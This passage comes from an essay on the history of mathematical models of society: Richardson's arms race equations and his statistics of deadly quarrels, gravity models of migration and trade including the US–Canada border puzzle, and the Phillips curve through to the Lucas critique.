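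He also could not check the line against the following year, 1914, when it would have put total spending at about £400 million, because the countries were at war by August. The equations describe armaments growing without limit but do not include a decision to go to war, and Smith notes that such growth could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. Richardson knew that arms races and wars were only loosely linked. By his own count, historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

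### Other rivalries

Later researchers tried to estimate the equations for other pairs of countries. Smith, an economist who has worked on this for decades, concludes that there is only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases, because their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted an action-reaction pattern fairly well. But the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became openly nuclear powers, so a relation estimated from their conventional rivalry apparently did not apply to a nuclear one.

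One difficulty is that *x* can be measured in many ways. A researcher can use spending, spending as a share of national income, or the number of warheads, and must also choose an exchange rate, a time lag and which other influences to include. The results are sensitive to these choices. Smith warns that a researcher can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed, while a believer in the model can blame any failure on the choice of measure. The mathematics also becomes more complicated with more than two countries, since three can be unstable together even when every pair is stable.

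Mathematicians have continued to extend the model despite these problems. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds time lags, changing hostility and a nonlinear term for propaganda. Such work can establish what follows from more realistic assumptions, but every added term also needs a value, and the existing data were barely enough to determine the values of the original six.

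Richardson might not have been surprised, since he called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are still a good classroom model of how two governments arming only for defence could frighten each other into an arms race.

### Counting deadly quarrels

For his statistical work, Richardson used histories and police records to list every quarrel since 1820 that had caused deaths and had ended, and sorted them by the number killed. He called them all "deadly quarrels", from murders to world wars. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, relates that Richardson was wary of fictitious accuracy and recorded deaths only as powers of ten. Three estimates of Union army deaths in the American Civil War were 359,528, 279,376 and 166,623. As powers of ten they are 5.6, 5.4 and 5.2, which shows that they roughly agree and that their last few digits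 are meaningless. Richardson took the same care with borders. Neighbouring countries gave different lengths for their common frontier, and he realised that the length depends on the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bends. Benoit Mandelbrot later built on this in his work on fractals.

Richardson found two patterns in the wars. The first is that new wars begin at random, at a roughly constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Wars between states have begun about once every 1.91 years since 1823. If the rate is constant, a typical century should have about 59 years in which no such war begins, 31 with one new war, 8 with two and 2 with more. In such a process, a quiet decade does not change the chance of a war beginning the next year.

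The second pattern is that the sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which huge values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Richardson proposed a power law, where the frequency of wars with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power. If that power is −1.53, a modern estimate, then of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 should reach 100,000, about 9 a million and about 3 ten million. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of wars by the same factor, so there is no typical size beyond which wars effectively stop.

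Wars vary in size far more than people vary in height. The tallest man on record was 2.72 metres, only 1.6 times the average, whereas the Second World War killed about 2,100 times as many soldiers as the median war between states. Quetelet could rely on averages becoming stable as he counted more people, but the average size of a war does not stabilise in this way, because a single new war can be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

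This makes the danger easy to overlook. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel give an example in the volume that Gleditsch edited. Two of the 362 wars in their data up to 1945 were at least as large as the First World War, so they give each new war a 0.6% chance of becoming that large. Over 200 wars, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 70%. That leaves a 30% chance of none, in which case people might well think the danger had passed.

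### Has the world become more peaceful?

No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the world wars, and historians call this period the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether this peace could be due to chance. He presented the analysis again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which covers wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

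Clauset first checked Richardson's two patterns. A power law is a good fit for the sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, but not for smaller wars. A constant rate fits the timing of wars less well. It is compatible with the timing as a whole, but it would produce a gap as long as the longest one observed, 18 years, in only a few records out of a hundred.

He then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so any trend in a simulated history arose by chance. He counted wars with at least 26,625 deaths as large. In reality, ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939 and only five between 1940 and 2003. But 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace, and 11% contained one as violent as 1914 to 1939.

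The 62% figure somewhat favours the idea that nothing changed, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the two centuries. A stricter test looks only at the last 64 years. If the 24 large wars came at a constant rate, five or fewer would fall in that period about 10% of the time. That is still too often to rule out luck, especially since people noticed this period because it was quiet.

Clauset also ran the simulations forward and found that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He told Nautilus that a model that included who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait.

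The wait is this long mostly because 95 wars are a small sample, so it is not evidence that the danger is unchanged. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data are equally consistent with wars of more than five million deaths having become nearly impossible after 1945. They also object to treating the usual 5% threshold as a strict cutoff, since fifty more peaceful years would already be fairly strong evidence of a change.

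Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same dataset. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest, and did not assume that any change came in 1945. For each possible date, they fitted one distribution to the wars before it and another to the wars after it. The date that gave the best fit was 1950, the year the Korean War began. They found a significant decline after that date in the size that a quarter of wars exceeded.

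The date is uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The method also assumes there is exactly one change and gives a date even if nothing changed, so the evidence for a decline has to come from the estimated size of the change. In *Wars and Whales*, Cunen (2018) called the work a form of "hypothesis generation", which seems about right. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) allowed for several changes and found them in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. The dates of 1910 and 1950 suggest that the age of the world wars may have been the exception, rather than the peace that followed.

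Much of the remaining dispute is about which question to ask. When Spagat and van Weezel divided deaths by world population, included civil wars and moved the break to 1950, they could almost always reject the hypothesis of no change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found little evidence of a decline in raw battle deaths, but more evidence of one after adjusting for population. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. He is right if the aim is to understand what produces wars. But estimating a random person's chance of dying in battle requires dividing by population, and that chance has probably fallen.

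Even Clauset's careful analysis is too precise when it estimates a 43% chance per century, plus or minus one percentage point, of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. One war in 95 was that large and about 52 wars begin per century, which gives 42% with hardly any further theory, so the estimate depends heavily on a single event. Using his power law instead, and moving the exponent up or down by its standard error of 0.07, gives a chance between about 23% and 55%.

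### How wars become large

Richardson found patterns but no mechanism to explain them. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. Using data on battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. Fighting was about as likely to escalate by a given factor as to subside by it. Each further year of war brought roughly a 10% risk that deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would increase tenfold or more. Because these changes multiply from year to year, small differences become enormous.

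To test this, they simulated civil wars by drawing a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly changes from the historical record. The simulated sizes closely matched the real ones, although the model had no adjustable parameters. Without escalation, the match was poor. The evidence for wars between states is weaker because only 18 had usable yearly changes. The researchers therefore borrowed the changes from civil wars, multiplied the initial death tolls by 20 and doubled the speed of escalation. With those adjustments, the sizes matched.

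They also found a limit to Richardson's law. Civil wars tend to subside once they kill more than about 500 people a year, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits and money. Wars between states show no such tendency, since states can conscript, tax and call on allies. As a result, there are fewer very large civil wars than the power law implies. The law therefore applies much less widely than Richardson thought when he used it for everything from murders to world wars.

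The same mechanism explains why nobody can forecast the size of a particular war. The model's most likely toll for a hypothetical civil war in the United States is around 10,000 battle deaths, but most of the probability is spread between 1,000 and a million.

### Why the statistics lasted

Richardson brought the same mathematical skill to both projects, but his statistics of wars outlasted his arms race equations, partly because he had more evidence for them. He had dozens of wars to count but only four points for his arms race line, and a claim that asserts more needs more data. The statistics also had definite variables. Researchers argue about how many soldiers died in a war, but they agree on what they are trying to count, whereas the *x* in the arms race equations changed its meaning within three years.

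Richardson's statistical claims were also modest enough to test against later events. His data on wars ended in 1945, and Clauset added nearly 60 years of data that Richardson had not used. Clauset re-estimated the rate and the exponent, so this was not a pure out-of-sample prediction, but the later data could have contradicted the form of either pattern, and they did not. Richardson had not predicted which countries would fight or when, so a single unexpected war could not refute his claims.

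Richardson's statistics of wars make more modest claims than his arms race equations, but they offer no way to prevent a war. Governments could learn from the equations what to change, such as their fear, their grievances or their trade, and Richardson must have valued that, since he wanted above all to stop wars. A foreign minister in a crisis can do little with a power law. It is more useful to people who must prepare for wars they cannot foresee, because it gives them reason not to assume that the largest war so far is the largest possible.

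## The gravity law, from migration to trade

Unlike Richardson's arms race equations, the gravity law became a tool that governments could use, although it began as a much plainer imitation of physics. The simplest form of the law is that the flow of people, goods or messages between two places is proportional to the product of their sizes and falls with the distance between them. Larch, Shikher and Yotov (2025), in *Estimating Gravity Equations*, call the trade version the most successful empirical model in international economics.

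People found the pattern several times before anyone had a theory of it. *The forgotten discovery of gravity models* (Odlyzko, 2015) traces it to 1846, when the engineer Henri-Guillaume Desart derived a version from Belgian railway passenger records. In the 1870s and 1880s, the geographer Ernst Ravenstein used British censuses to derive similar rules for migration.

Even a rough rule like this would have been useful to Victorian railway planners. They expected most of their revenue to come from travel between the big cities at either end of a line, so they favoured direct routes that bypassed smaller towns. Odlyzko imagines two cities of 100,000 people, 250 miles apart, with two towns of 25,000 between them, each 100 miles from the nearer city. If the number of trips falls with the square of the distance and fares rise in proportion to distance, travel between the two cities brings in only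 29% of the revenue. Mark Casson later used a gravity model to design an alternative British network, and found that it could have carried the traffic of 1914 and been about 25% cheaper to build. Casson had the benefit of hindsight, but Desart's result was in print while investors were still choosing the routes.

### Stewart's demographic physics

John Q. Stewart, an astrophysicist at Princeton, took up the idea around 1940 and expressed it in the full vocabulary of mechanics. Like Quetelet a century earlier, he called his subject social physics. He kept Newton's formulas but replaced the masses with numbers of people. The table leaves out signs and constants.

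| Quantity | Newton | Stewart |
|---|---|---|
| Force between two bodies | *m*₁*m*₂/*d*² | *N*₁*N*₂/*d*² |
| Energy of the pair | *m*₁*m*₂/*d* | *N*₁*N*₂/*d* |
| Potential at a point | *m*/*d* | *N*/*d* |

Stewart most often used potential, which measures a population's influence on a distant place. A million people 100 miles away count for as much as 100,000 people 10 miles away. The total potential at a point is the sum of the contributions of everyone in the country, and Stewart mapped it with contour lines like those on a weather chart.

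Stewart first tested the rule on Princeton's alumni. *Big Data, Social Physics, and Spatial Analysis* (Barnes and Wilson, 2014) describes how he spent his 1939 Christmas holiday calculating how many of the 20,438 people in the alumni directory should live in each state, given its population and its distance from New Jersey. The actual numbers "more or less" agreed. *Population Potential in Metropolitan Areas* (Roether, 1949) lists further evidence. Attendance at the New York World's Fair followed the same rule except close to New York, and so did sales of a St. Louis newspaper outside the city. Stewart also found that rural population density rose with the square of potential, and that rural rents, death rates and suicide rates tended to rise with potential too.

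The alumni and newspaper data are decent evidence that contact falls with distance. The data on rents and death rates are much weaker evidence. Potential in the United States is high in the Northeast and falls to the west, so almost any of the many things that differ between Massachusetts and Nevada would correlate with it, whether or not distant people had any influence on them. Roether compared potential with rents, shop sales and traffic in the Boston area, and judged the results inconclusive as to the idea's practical use.

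Others proposed similar formulas. In 1931 the marketing researcher William Reilly had proposed that two cities attract shoppers from a place between them in proportion to their populations and in inverse proportion to the square of the distance. Under this rule, if cities of 400,000 and 100,000 are 90 miles apart, the boundary between their trading areas would be 60 miles from the larger one. George Zipf, a linguist at Harvard, found that bus journeys, railway tickets and telephone calls between pairs of cities varied with the product of the populations divided by the distance, not by its square. He attributed this to a general tendency to save effort. Nothing in the physics could explain why shopping followed Stewart's formula for force but telephone calls followed his formula for energy.

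### What doubling the distance does

For trade, economists replace populations with the sizes of economies:

trade = *G* × *Y*₁ × *Y*₂ / *d*^θ

Here *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the two countries' gross domestic products, *d* is the distance between them, *G* is a constant and θ sets how fast trade falls with distance. Suppose two countries 1,000 kilometres apart trade $10 billion a year. If θ is 1, they would trade $5 billion at 2,000 kilometres and $1.25 billion at 8,000. If θ is 2, as in Newton's law, they would trade $2.5 billion and about $160 million at those distances.

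Estimates of θ are close to 1. Trade is also close to proportional to economic size. Head and Mayer (2013), in *Gravity Equations*, plot Japan's trade with the members of the European Union, which are all about equally far from Japan and share a trade policy. In 2006 a member with a 10% larger economy bought about 10% more from Japan and sold about 10% more to it.

### From analogy to derivation

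The economist Walter Isard brought the idea into trade theory in 1954. *A Theory of Enormous Gravity* (Moran, 2020) quotes his wish to "adapt the potential concept" from the physical sciences. In 1962 Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who had trained as a physicist, fitted an equation for trade between pairs of countries to data, and conceded that the deviations from it were considerable. Economists went on using his equation for decades, but most trade theorists ignored it. In a 1984 review of the field, Alan Deardorff called the equation's theoretical heritage "dubious".

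James Anderson had already derived the law from ordinary consumer demand in 1979. Suppose that each country makes a different good, and that people everywhere have the same tastes and want some of every good. If trade has no costs, a country that earns 5% of the world's income must sell goods worth 5% of the world's income. Because tastes are the same everywhere, it receives 5% of every country's spending. Exports from country *i* to country *j* are therefore *Y*ᵢ*Y*ⱼ/*Y*_W, where *Y*_W is the income of the whole world. The product of the two incomes comes only from accounting for spending, and doesn't describe an attraction as the product of masses does in Newton's law.

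Costs come in next. Let *t* be the factor by which trade costs raise the price of *i*'s goods in *j*, so that *t* is 1.2 if they cost 20% more there. Buyers switch to other goods at a rate that depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is greater than 1 and is higher when goods from different countries are closer substitutes. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, put the result in a simple form, assuming that costs are the same in both directions:

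exports from *i* to *j* = (*Y*ᵢ*Y*ⱼ/*Y*_W) × (*t*/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))^(1−σ)

The terms *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ, which they call multilateral resistance, are averages of the barriers that each country faces with all its trading partners. The higher these averages are, the more the two countries trade with each other. Head and Mayer credit Paul Krugman with a thought experiment that shows why. If two small neighbouring countries moved from the middle of Europe to Mars, the distance between them would stay the same, but they would trade far more with each other because everyone else would be far away.

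The analogy with physics fails because trade between two countries also depends on third countries. Buyers have limited budgets, so money spent on one country's goods is not available for another's. By contrast, gravitational forces add up, so the pull between the Earth and the Moon is the same wherever Jupiter is. A borrowed equation can fit well and still leave out an influence like that of third countries, and the same could happen with the physics that some writers apply to advanced AI.

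The derivation also accounts for the exponent. If trade costs rise with distance as *d*^ρ, then θ is ρ(σ − 1). If σ is 5 and θ is 0.9, ρ is about 0.22. Doubling the distance then raises the delivered price by about 17%, and buyers cut their spending on the good by 46%, other things equal. Newton's exponent of 2 fits the geometry of space, because an influence that spreads evenly in all directions is distributed over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. The exponent for trade depends on how fast trade costs rise with distance and how readily people switch between goods, so it need not be a whole number or the same for cement and software.

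### The border between the United States and Canada

Anderson's derivation had little effect until economists needed it to explain a strange result. In 1995 John McCallum used 1988 data to compare trade among Canadian provinces with trade between provinces and American states. After adjusting for size and distance, he found that provinces traded 22 times as much with each other as with states. The gap seemed far too large for one of the most open borders in the world.

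Anderson and van Wincoop repeated McCallum's calculation with 1993 data and then applied the full theory. The table shows trade inside each country as a multiple of trade across the border, adjusted for size and, in McCallum's method, for distance.

| Method | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| McCallum's equation | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Consistent with the theory | 10.7 | 2.2 |

McCallum's equation gives very different answers for the two sides of the same border. The theory also gives two different numbers, but it explains why they should differ. Anderson and van Wincoop illustrate this with a world of 102 equal regions, two in a small country and 100 in a large one. Without a border, every region sells one unit to every region, including itself. Suppose a border then cuts trade between the two countries by 20%. Each region in the small country sells 20 fewer units abroad and has to sell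 them at home instead, ten to itself and ten to the other region in its country. Trade between the two small-country regions rises from 1 unit to 11, which is 13.75 times the 0.8 units that each region sells to a region across the border. Each region in the large country has only 0.4 units to redirect, spread over 100 regions, so trade at home hardly changes and the ratio is much smaller.

Anderson and van Wincoop estimate that the border reduces trade between US states and Canadian provinces by 44%, and that borders raise trade among the provinces to about six times what it would be without them. Most of the factor of 10.7 therefore comes from extra trade within Canada.

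The theory changed the estimates in two ways. Multilateral resistance depends on distances and borders, so when a regression omits it, the estimated effects of those variables include part of its effect. Removing a border would also change multilateral resistance, and McCallum's ratio does not account for this. Provinces are farther than states from most of their potential customers, so his ratio would be above 1 even if the border had no effect. Anderson and van Wincoop traced nearly all of the exaggeration to this problem and very little to a biased distance coefficient. McCallum had been careful not to claim that trade would rise 22-fold without the border, but his equation gave no way to calculate how much it would rise.

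Even with the theory, the size of the border barrier remains uncertain. The 44% figure barely depends on σ, but the barrier is equivalent to a tariff of 48% if σ is 5 and only 9% if σ is 20, and economists disagree about which values are realistic.

Later theorists derived the same equation from different assumptions, such as differences in technology or in the productivity of firms. A good fit therefore cannot show which account of trade is true. But people can use the equation without knowing which account is true, which is an advantage for policy. The result holds for many models of trade but not all, and Larch and colleagues list several that lead to other equations.

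### How steady the distance effect is

*The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2006) collected 1,467 estimates of θ from 103 papers, covering trade from 1870 to 2001. All but one had the expected sign, and the average was 0.91. Head and Mayer extended the collection to 1,835 estimates. The average was 0.93 across all of them and 1.1 among those that made some allowance for multilateral resistance.

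The estimates agree impressively well on the direction and rough size of the effect, but θ is not a constant of nature. Ninety per cent of Disdier and Head's estimates lie between 0.28 and 1.55. Doubling the distance cuts trade by 18% at the low end of that range and by 66% at the high end. Some of this spread comes from differences in method and some from real differences between goods, countries and periods.

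More surprisingly, the effect has not faded. Disdier and Head found that it grew around the middle of the twentieth century and stayed high, even while journalists were claiming that distance no longer mattered. Dhanani (2026), in *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade*, assembled 2,700 estimates from 197 studies and also found no decline. This may be partly because only relative costs matter in the theory. If all trade costs fall by the same proportion, including those within countries, the pattern of trade stays the same. Yotov argued in 2012 that the effect of distance on international trade does decline when measured against its effect on domestic trade.

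Freight costs are too small to explain how much distance reduces trade. Disdier and Head cite a calculation that the estimated effect is about ten times larger than freight costs can account for, and a study that found a similar effect for digital goods that people consume over the internet. Unfamiliarity and cultural differences are plausible causes, but nobody has established how much each contributes. The derivation shows how trade costs reduce trade but doesn't identify what those costs are.

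### Use in policy, and a dispute about currencies

Governments mostly use the equation to estimate what a trade agreement, a tariff or a sanction does to trade. An analyst first estimates how much more the members of past agreements trade than the equation predicts from their sizes and distances. The median estimate in Head and Mayer's collection, among studies that allow for multilateral resistance, is 32% more. Head and Mayer check whether this is plausible by calculating the tariff cut that would have the same effect, and get a reasonable 5.7%. The analyst then solves the whole model with and without the new agreement, so that the forecast includes the trade that members divert from other countries.

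The guide by Larch and colleagues illustrates current practice. The three economists, including Shikher of the US International Trade Commission, write that government agencies often ask them whether the equation works with data from a single country. It does, though with poorer control for multilateral resistance. They make fifteen recommendations, such as including domestic trade and estimating the equation in its multiplicative form instead of taking logarithms. They complain that many policy reports, and some recent papers in top journals, still leave out multilateral resistance, more than twenty years after Anderson and van Wincoop showed why it matters.

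The gravity model's record is weaker in forecasting. Moran, who admires the model, notes that researchers have mostly been content with a good fit and stable coefficients, and have done little to test predictions. Economists used gravity models to forecast the effects of Britain's departure from the European Union, but he thinks the estimates are too uncertain to verify easily.

The best-known dispute is about shared currencies. In 2000 Andrew Rose estimated that countries with a common currency trade more than three times as much with each other as otherwise similar pairs do. If the currency caused the extra trade, this would have been a strong argument for joining the euro. But countries that already trade heavily have more to gain from a common currency, so their trade may partly explain why they share one. Later researchers gave each pair of countries its own baseline, so that the estimate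 depended only on changes over time. In one study of the euro, adding these baselines and controlling for each country's circumstances in each year changed the estimated effect on trade from a gain of about 19% to a loss of about 9%. Other estimates range from almost nothing to a gain of around 50%.

Rose's critics doubted that the link between shared currencies and trade was invariant, and therefore that a government could increase trade by adopting a shared currency. They did not dispute that trade falls with distance, which has the advantage that governments can't choose it.

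### The physics that nobody uses

Stewart hoped for much more than a formula for flows. In *Concerning "Social Physics"* (1948), he put the name in quotation marks because the field was not yet an accepted science. A year later he thought it was time to drop them, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave him $15,000 to develop the field. By 1953 he was proposing that thermal, electromagnetic and chemical energy correspond to human meaning, feeling and authority. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who controlled the grant, replied that he could not see how anyone could "usefully assign quantitative measures" to a wide range of social values (quoted in Barnes and Wilson), and he did not renew the funding.

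Weaver was right, because Stewart could count alumni and measure miles but had no unit of feeling and no observation that could disprove the correspondence. Scott's Technocrats had tried to leave desire out of government because it has no unit, while Stewart assumed that physics would provide one.

Trade economists don't need demographic force or energy either, although both are easy to calculate. Newton needed force because it determines how bodies accelerate, but nobody has measured one population accelerating towards another. Energy is useful in physics because the total is conserved when it changes form, and Stewart had no evidence that *N*₁*N*₂/*d* is conserved. Without a conservation law, calling it energy adds nothing to the observation that nearby cities exchange more telephone calls.

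Potential has lasted longer. The geographer William Warntz mapped it for all 3,105 counties of the mainland United States in the 1960s. Trade economists still sometimes use a related index of a country's remoteness when they lack the data to estimate multilateral resistance properly, but the index is a poor substitute. When Anderson and van Wincoop added such an index to McCallum's equation, the border effect for Canada barely changed, from 16.4 to 16.3.

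## The Phillips curve and the economy treated as a machine to steer

Governments can push unemployment down by spending more or cutting interest rates. In 1958 Bill Phillips, an economist who had trained as an engineer, published a curve that seemed to show what lower unemployment would do to wages. The curve fitted nearly a century of British data, but it is now a standard example of a relation that can fail when governments rely on it.

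### Tanks, valves and late corrections

Phillips came from New Zealand to study sociology at the London School of Economics. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Phillips Machine*, he skipped his lectures to build a hydraulic model of the new macroeconomic equations in his landlady's garage in Croydon. He demonstrated it at the School in November 1949. The University of Cambridge, which keeps one of the few working machines, describes transparent tanks and pipes on a steel board the size of a wardrobe. Each tank stands for a sector of the British economy, and the water flowing between them stands for money. Unlike Scott's Technocrats, Phillips had equations for what his valves would do, but the equations were only as accurate as the theory behind them.

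In 1954 Phillips analysed how a government should operate the valves, treating the economy like an engine to be kept at a steady speed. A government can respond to the current gap between output and its target, to the sum of past gaps, or to how fast the gap is changing. Responding to the sum of past gaps eventually removes a persistent shortfall, but it tends to overshoot. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a cruise control that lets a car fall below 60 on a climb and compensates by doing 80 on the way down. Responding to how fast the gap is changing damps these swings.

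Delay makes overshooting much worse. Suppose output is 10 units below target and would stay there without intervention, and each quarter the government adds a boost equal to the latest shortfall it knows about. With current figures, the shortfall disappears in one quarter. With figures a quarter old, the government repeats the boost after the first one has worked, and output swings between 10 above target and 10 below it indefinitely. With figures two quarters old, output rises to 20 above target, then falls to 40 below, and the swings keep growing. If the government corrects only a quarter of the shortfall each time, it overshoots by less than 1.5 units even with figures two quarters old.

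This result has lasted. *Stabilization Theory and Policy*, written fifty years after the curve, relates Phillips's rules to the best policies that modern optimisation methods find.

### How Phillips drew the curve

Phillips expected wages to behave like other prices. When unemployment is low, employers bid against each other for staff and wages rise quickly, but when it is high, wages fall only slowly because workers resist cuts. Phillips (1958) tested this on British figures from 1861 to 1957 in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*.

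He drew the curve from the 53 years up to 1913. He sorted them into six groups by unemployment rate and averaged wage growth and unemployment within each group. Wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was falling than when it was rising, and he reasoned that this difference would roughly cancel within a group. To the six averages he fitted the equation

*y* + 0.900 = 9.638 × *x*^(−1.394)

where *y* is the yearly percentage growth in wage rates and *x* is the unemployment rate. He calculated 9.638 and −1.394 from the four groups with unemployment up to 5%. He then chose 0.900 by trial and error, so that the curve passed close to the other two. The equation implies that wages rise by 8.7% a year when unemployment is 1%, by 2.8% when it is 2%, and not at all when it is about 5.5%. At 11% they fall by 0.6%.

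A curve with three adjustable numbers should come close to six averages, so the fit before 1913 is weak evidence. Phillips also chose his data conveniently. The relation hardly appeared between 1879 and 1886, so he tried a different wage index for those years, found the relation there, and suggested that the first index was faulty. He may have been right, but he kept the first index for the other years, where the second gave a less regular pattern.

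Later data were a better test. From 1925 to 1929, the government held down demand to keep the pound at its pre-war value in gold. Unemployment averaged 10.94% and wages fell by 0.60% a year, close to the 0.56% the curve implied. But wages had fallen by 22% in 1921 and 19% in 1922, when the curve implied a fall of less than 1%. Phillips attributed much of this to the falling cost of living, to which many wage agreements were tied.

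The table compares the curve with the last ten years of his data.

| Year | Actual wage growth | Growth on the 1861–1913 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 1949 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 1950 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 1951 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| 1952 | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 1953 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1954 | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 1955 | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 1956 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 1957 | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Six of the ten years match to within 0.2 points. Phillips explained the large misses by a policy of wage restraint in 1949 and by soaring import prices around the Korean War. He had at least stated the exception for import prices at the start of his paper, with a worked example of how fast they would have to rise for it to apply. The close match also depends on comparing wages with unemployment seven months earlier, a delay he introduced after seeing that the points otherwise formed a loop around the curve. Even so, the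 three numbers in his equation came from data at least 35 years old. His equation has a far better record than Richardson's line through four points, yet Phillips called his conclusions tentative.

### A menu for policy

In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, Samuelson and Solow (1960) looked for the same relation in the United States. At first they found "points all over the place". Once they had set aside the years 1933 to 1941 and the early part of the First World War, they saw a pattern, but it had shifted over time. Early in the century, wages stopped rising when unemployment reached 4 or 5%, whereas after 1946 it seemed to take unemployment of about 8%.

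They then redrew the curve to show prices instead of wages. If output per worker grows by 2.5% a year, wages can grow at the same rate without pushing up prices. They roughly estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of about 5.5%, while unemployment of 3% would mean inflation of about 4.5%. They called the curve a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability.

They also warned that the menu applied only to the next few years and that policy might change it. A period of weak demand might improve the choices by lowering people's expectations of inflation, or worsen them by leaving more people permanently out of work. They had no evidence to decide between these possibilities.

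Historians disagree about how much harm Samuelson and Solow's menu did. Humphrey (1986) says that economists widely took the curve for a lasting set of options. James Forder's *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* finds that readers in the 1960s did not take the paper as a case for inflation. Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged “myth” of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, regards this kind of revision as an attempt to spare Samuelson embarrassment. The warnings are plainly in the paper, so it is unfair to accuse Samuelson and Solow of promising a permanent tradeoff. That doesn't tell us whether policymakers heeded the warnings.

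### What happens when people expect inflation

Phillips's equation has no term for the inflation people expect. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear once people came to expect higher inflation.

Workers care about what their wages will buy. Suppose prices have been stable and the government stimulates demand, so that employers offer higher wages. Workers take this for a real gain, more of them accept jobs, and unemployment falls. But prices are rising too. As Econlib explains, workers eventually notice and insist on raises that keep up with inflation. Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called the natural rate, the rate at which inflation matches what people expected, while inflation stays at its new level. To hold unemployment below the natural rate, the government has to keep inflation above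 what people expect, which means raising it repeatedly.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5% and people expect inflation to be the same as it was the year before. Suppose also that actual inflation is one point higher than they expect for each point of unemployment below 5%, and one point lower for each point above it.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
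| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 6 | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| 7 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 7% | 2% | 0% |

An economist who saw only the first two years would conclude that cutting unemployment by two points raises inflation by two points. By the fifth year unemployment is back where it started, but inflation is 6%. Removing that inflation takes three years of high unemployment, and average unemployment over the eight years is exactly 5%.

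The result depends on how people form expectations. If they recognise the policy at once, the government gains nothing even in the second year. If they firmly believe that inflation will soon return to zero, the original trade-off lasts as long as they believe it.

Samuelson and Solow had expected stable prices at 5.5% unemployment, but in 1975 American unemployment averaged 8.5% and consumer prices rose by about 9%. Phelps and Friedman had predicted this kind of failure. But the price of oil had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. An oil shock that large raises prices and destroys jobs whatever people expect, and Phillips had made an exception for import shocks. The figures for 1971 are better evidence because they predate the oil shock. Unemployment was about 6% that year, and prices still rose by more than 4%.

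Bringing inflation down raised unemployment, as in the second half of the example. Economics Help's *Which view of Phillips Curve is correct?* reports that American inflation fell from 15% to 2.5% between 1979 and 1983 while unemployment rose from 5% to 11%, so a short-run trade-off still existed.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas drew on the case of the Phillips curve to make a general argument about econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to economic statistics. He described the argument as a single syllogism, which runs as follows with one assumption made explicit.

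1. The equations in an econometric model describe how people decide what to buy, produce and charge.
2. People's best decisions depend on how they expect prices, incomes and taxes to behave.
3. A change of policy changes how prices, incomes or taxes behave, and people come to understand this.
4. Therefore, a change of policy changes the equations.

Lucas used the example of an investment tax credit to show that the effect can be large. Economists had assumed a credit was permanent when they estimated how much firms would invest in response. But governments often use credits to lift the economy out of a slump, and firms that expect a credit to end next year have a strong reason to invest now. With plausible numbers, Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, and returning after about five, would have 4.5 times the estimated effect. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat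 lower, because firms can't adjust their investment instantly.

His example for the Phillips curve involves sellers who see their own price immediately but learn the general price level only later. A higher price might mean that customers want more of their product, which is a reason to produce more, or that all prices have risen, which is not. They judge by experience, and total output differs from normal by

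θβ(*p* − *p*ᵉ), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

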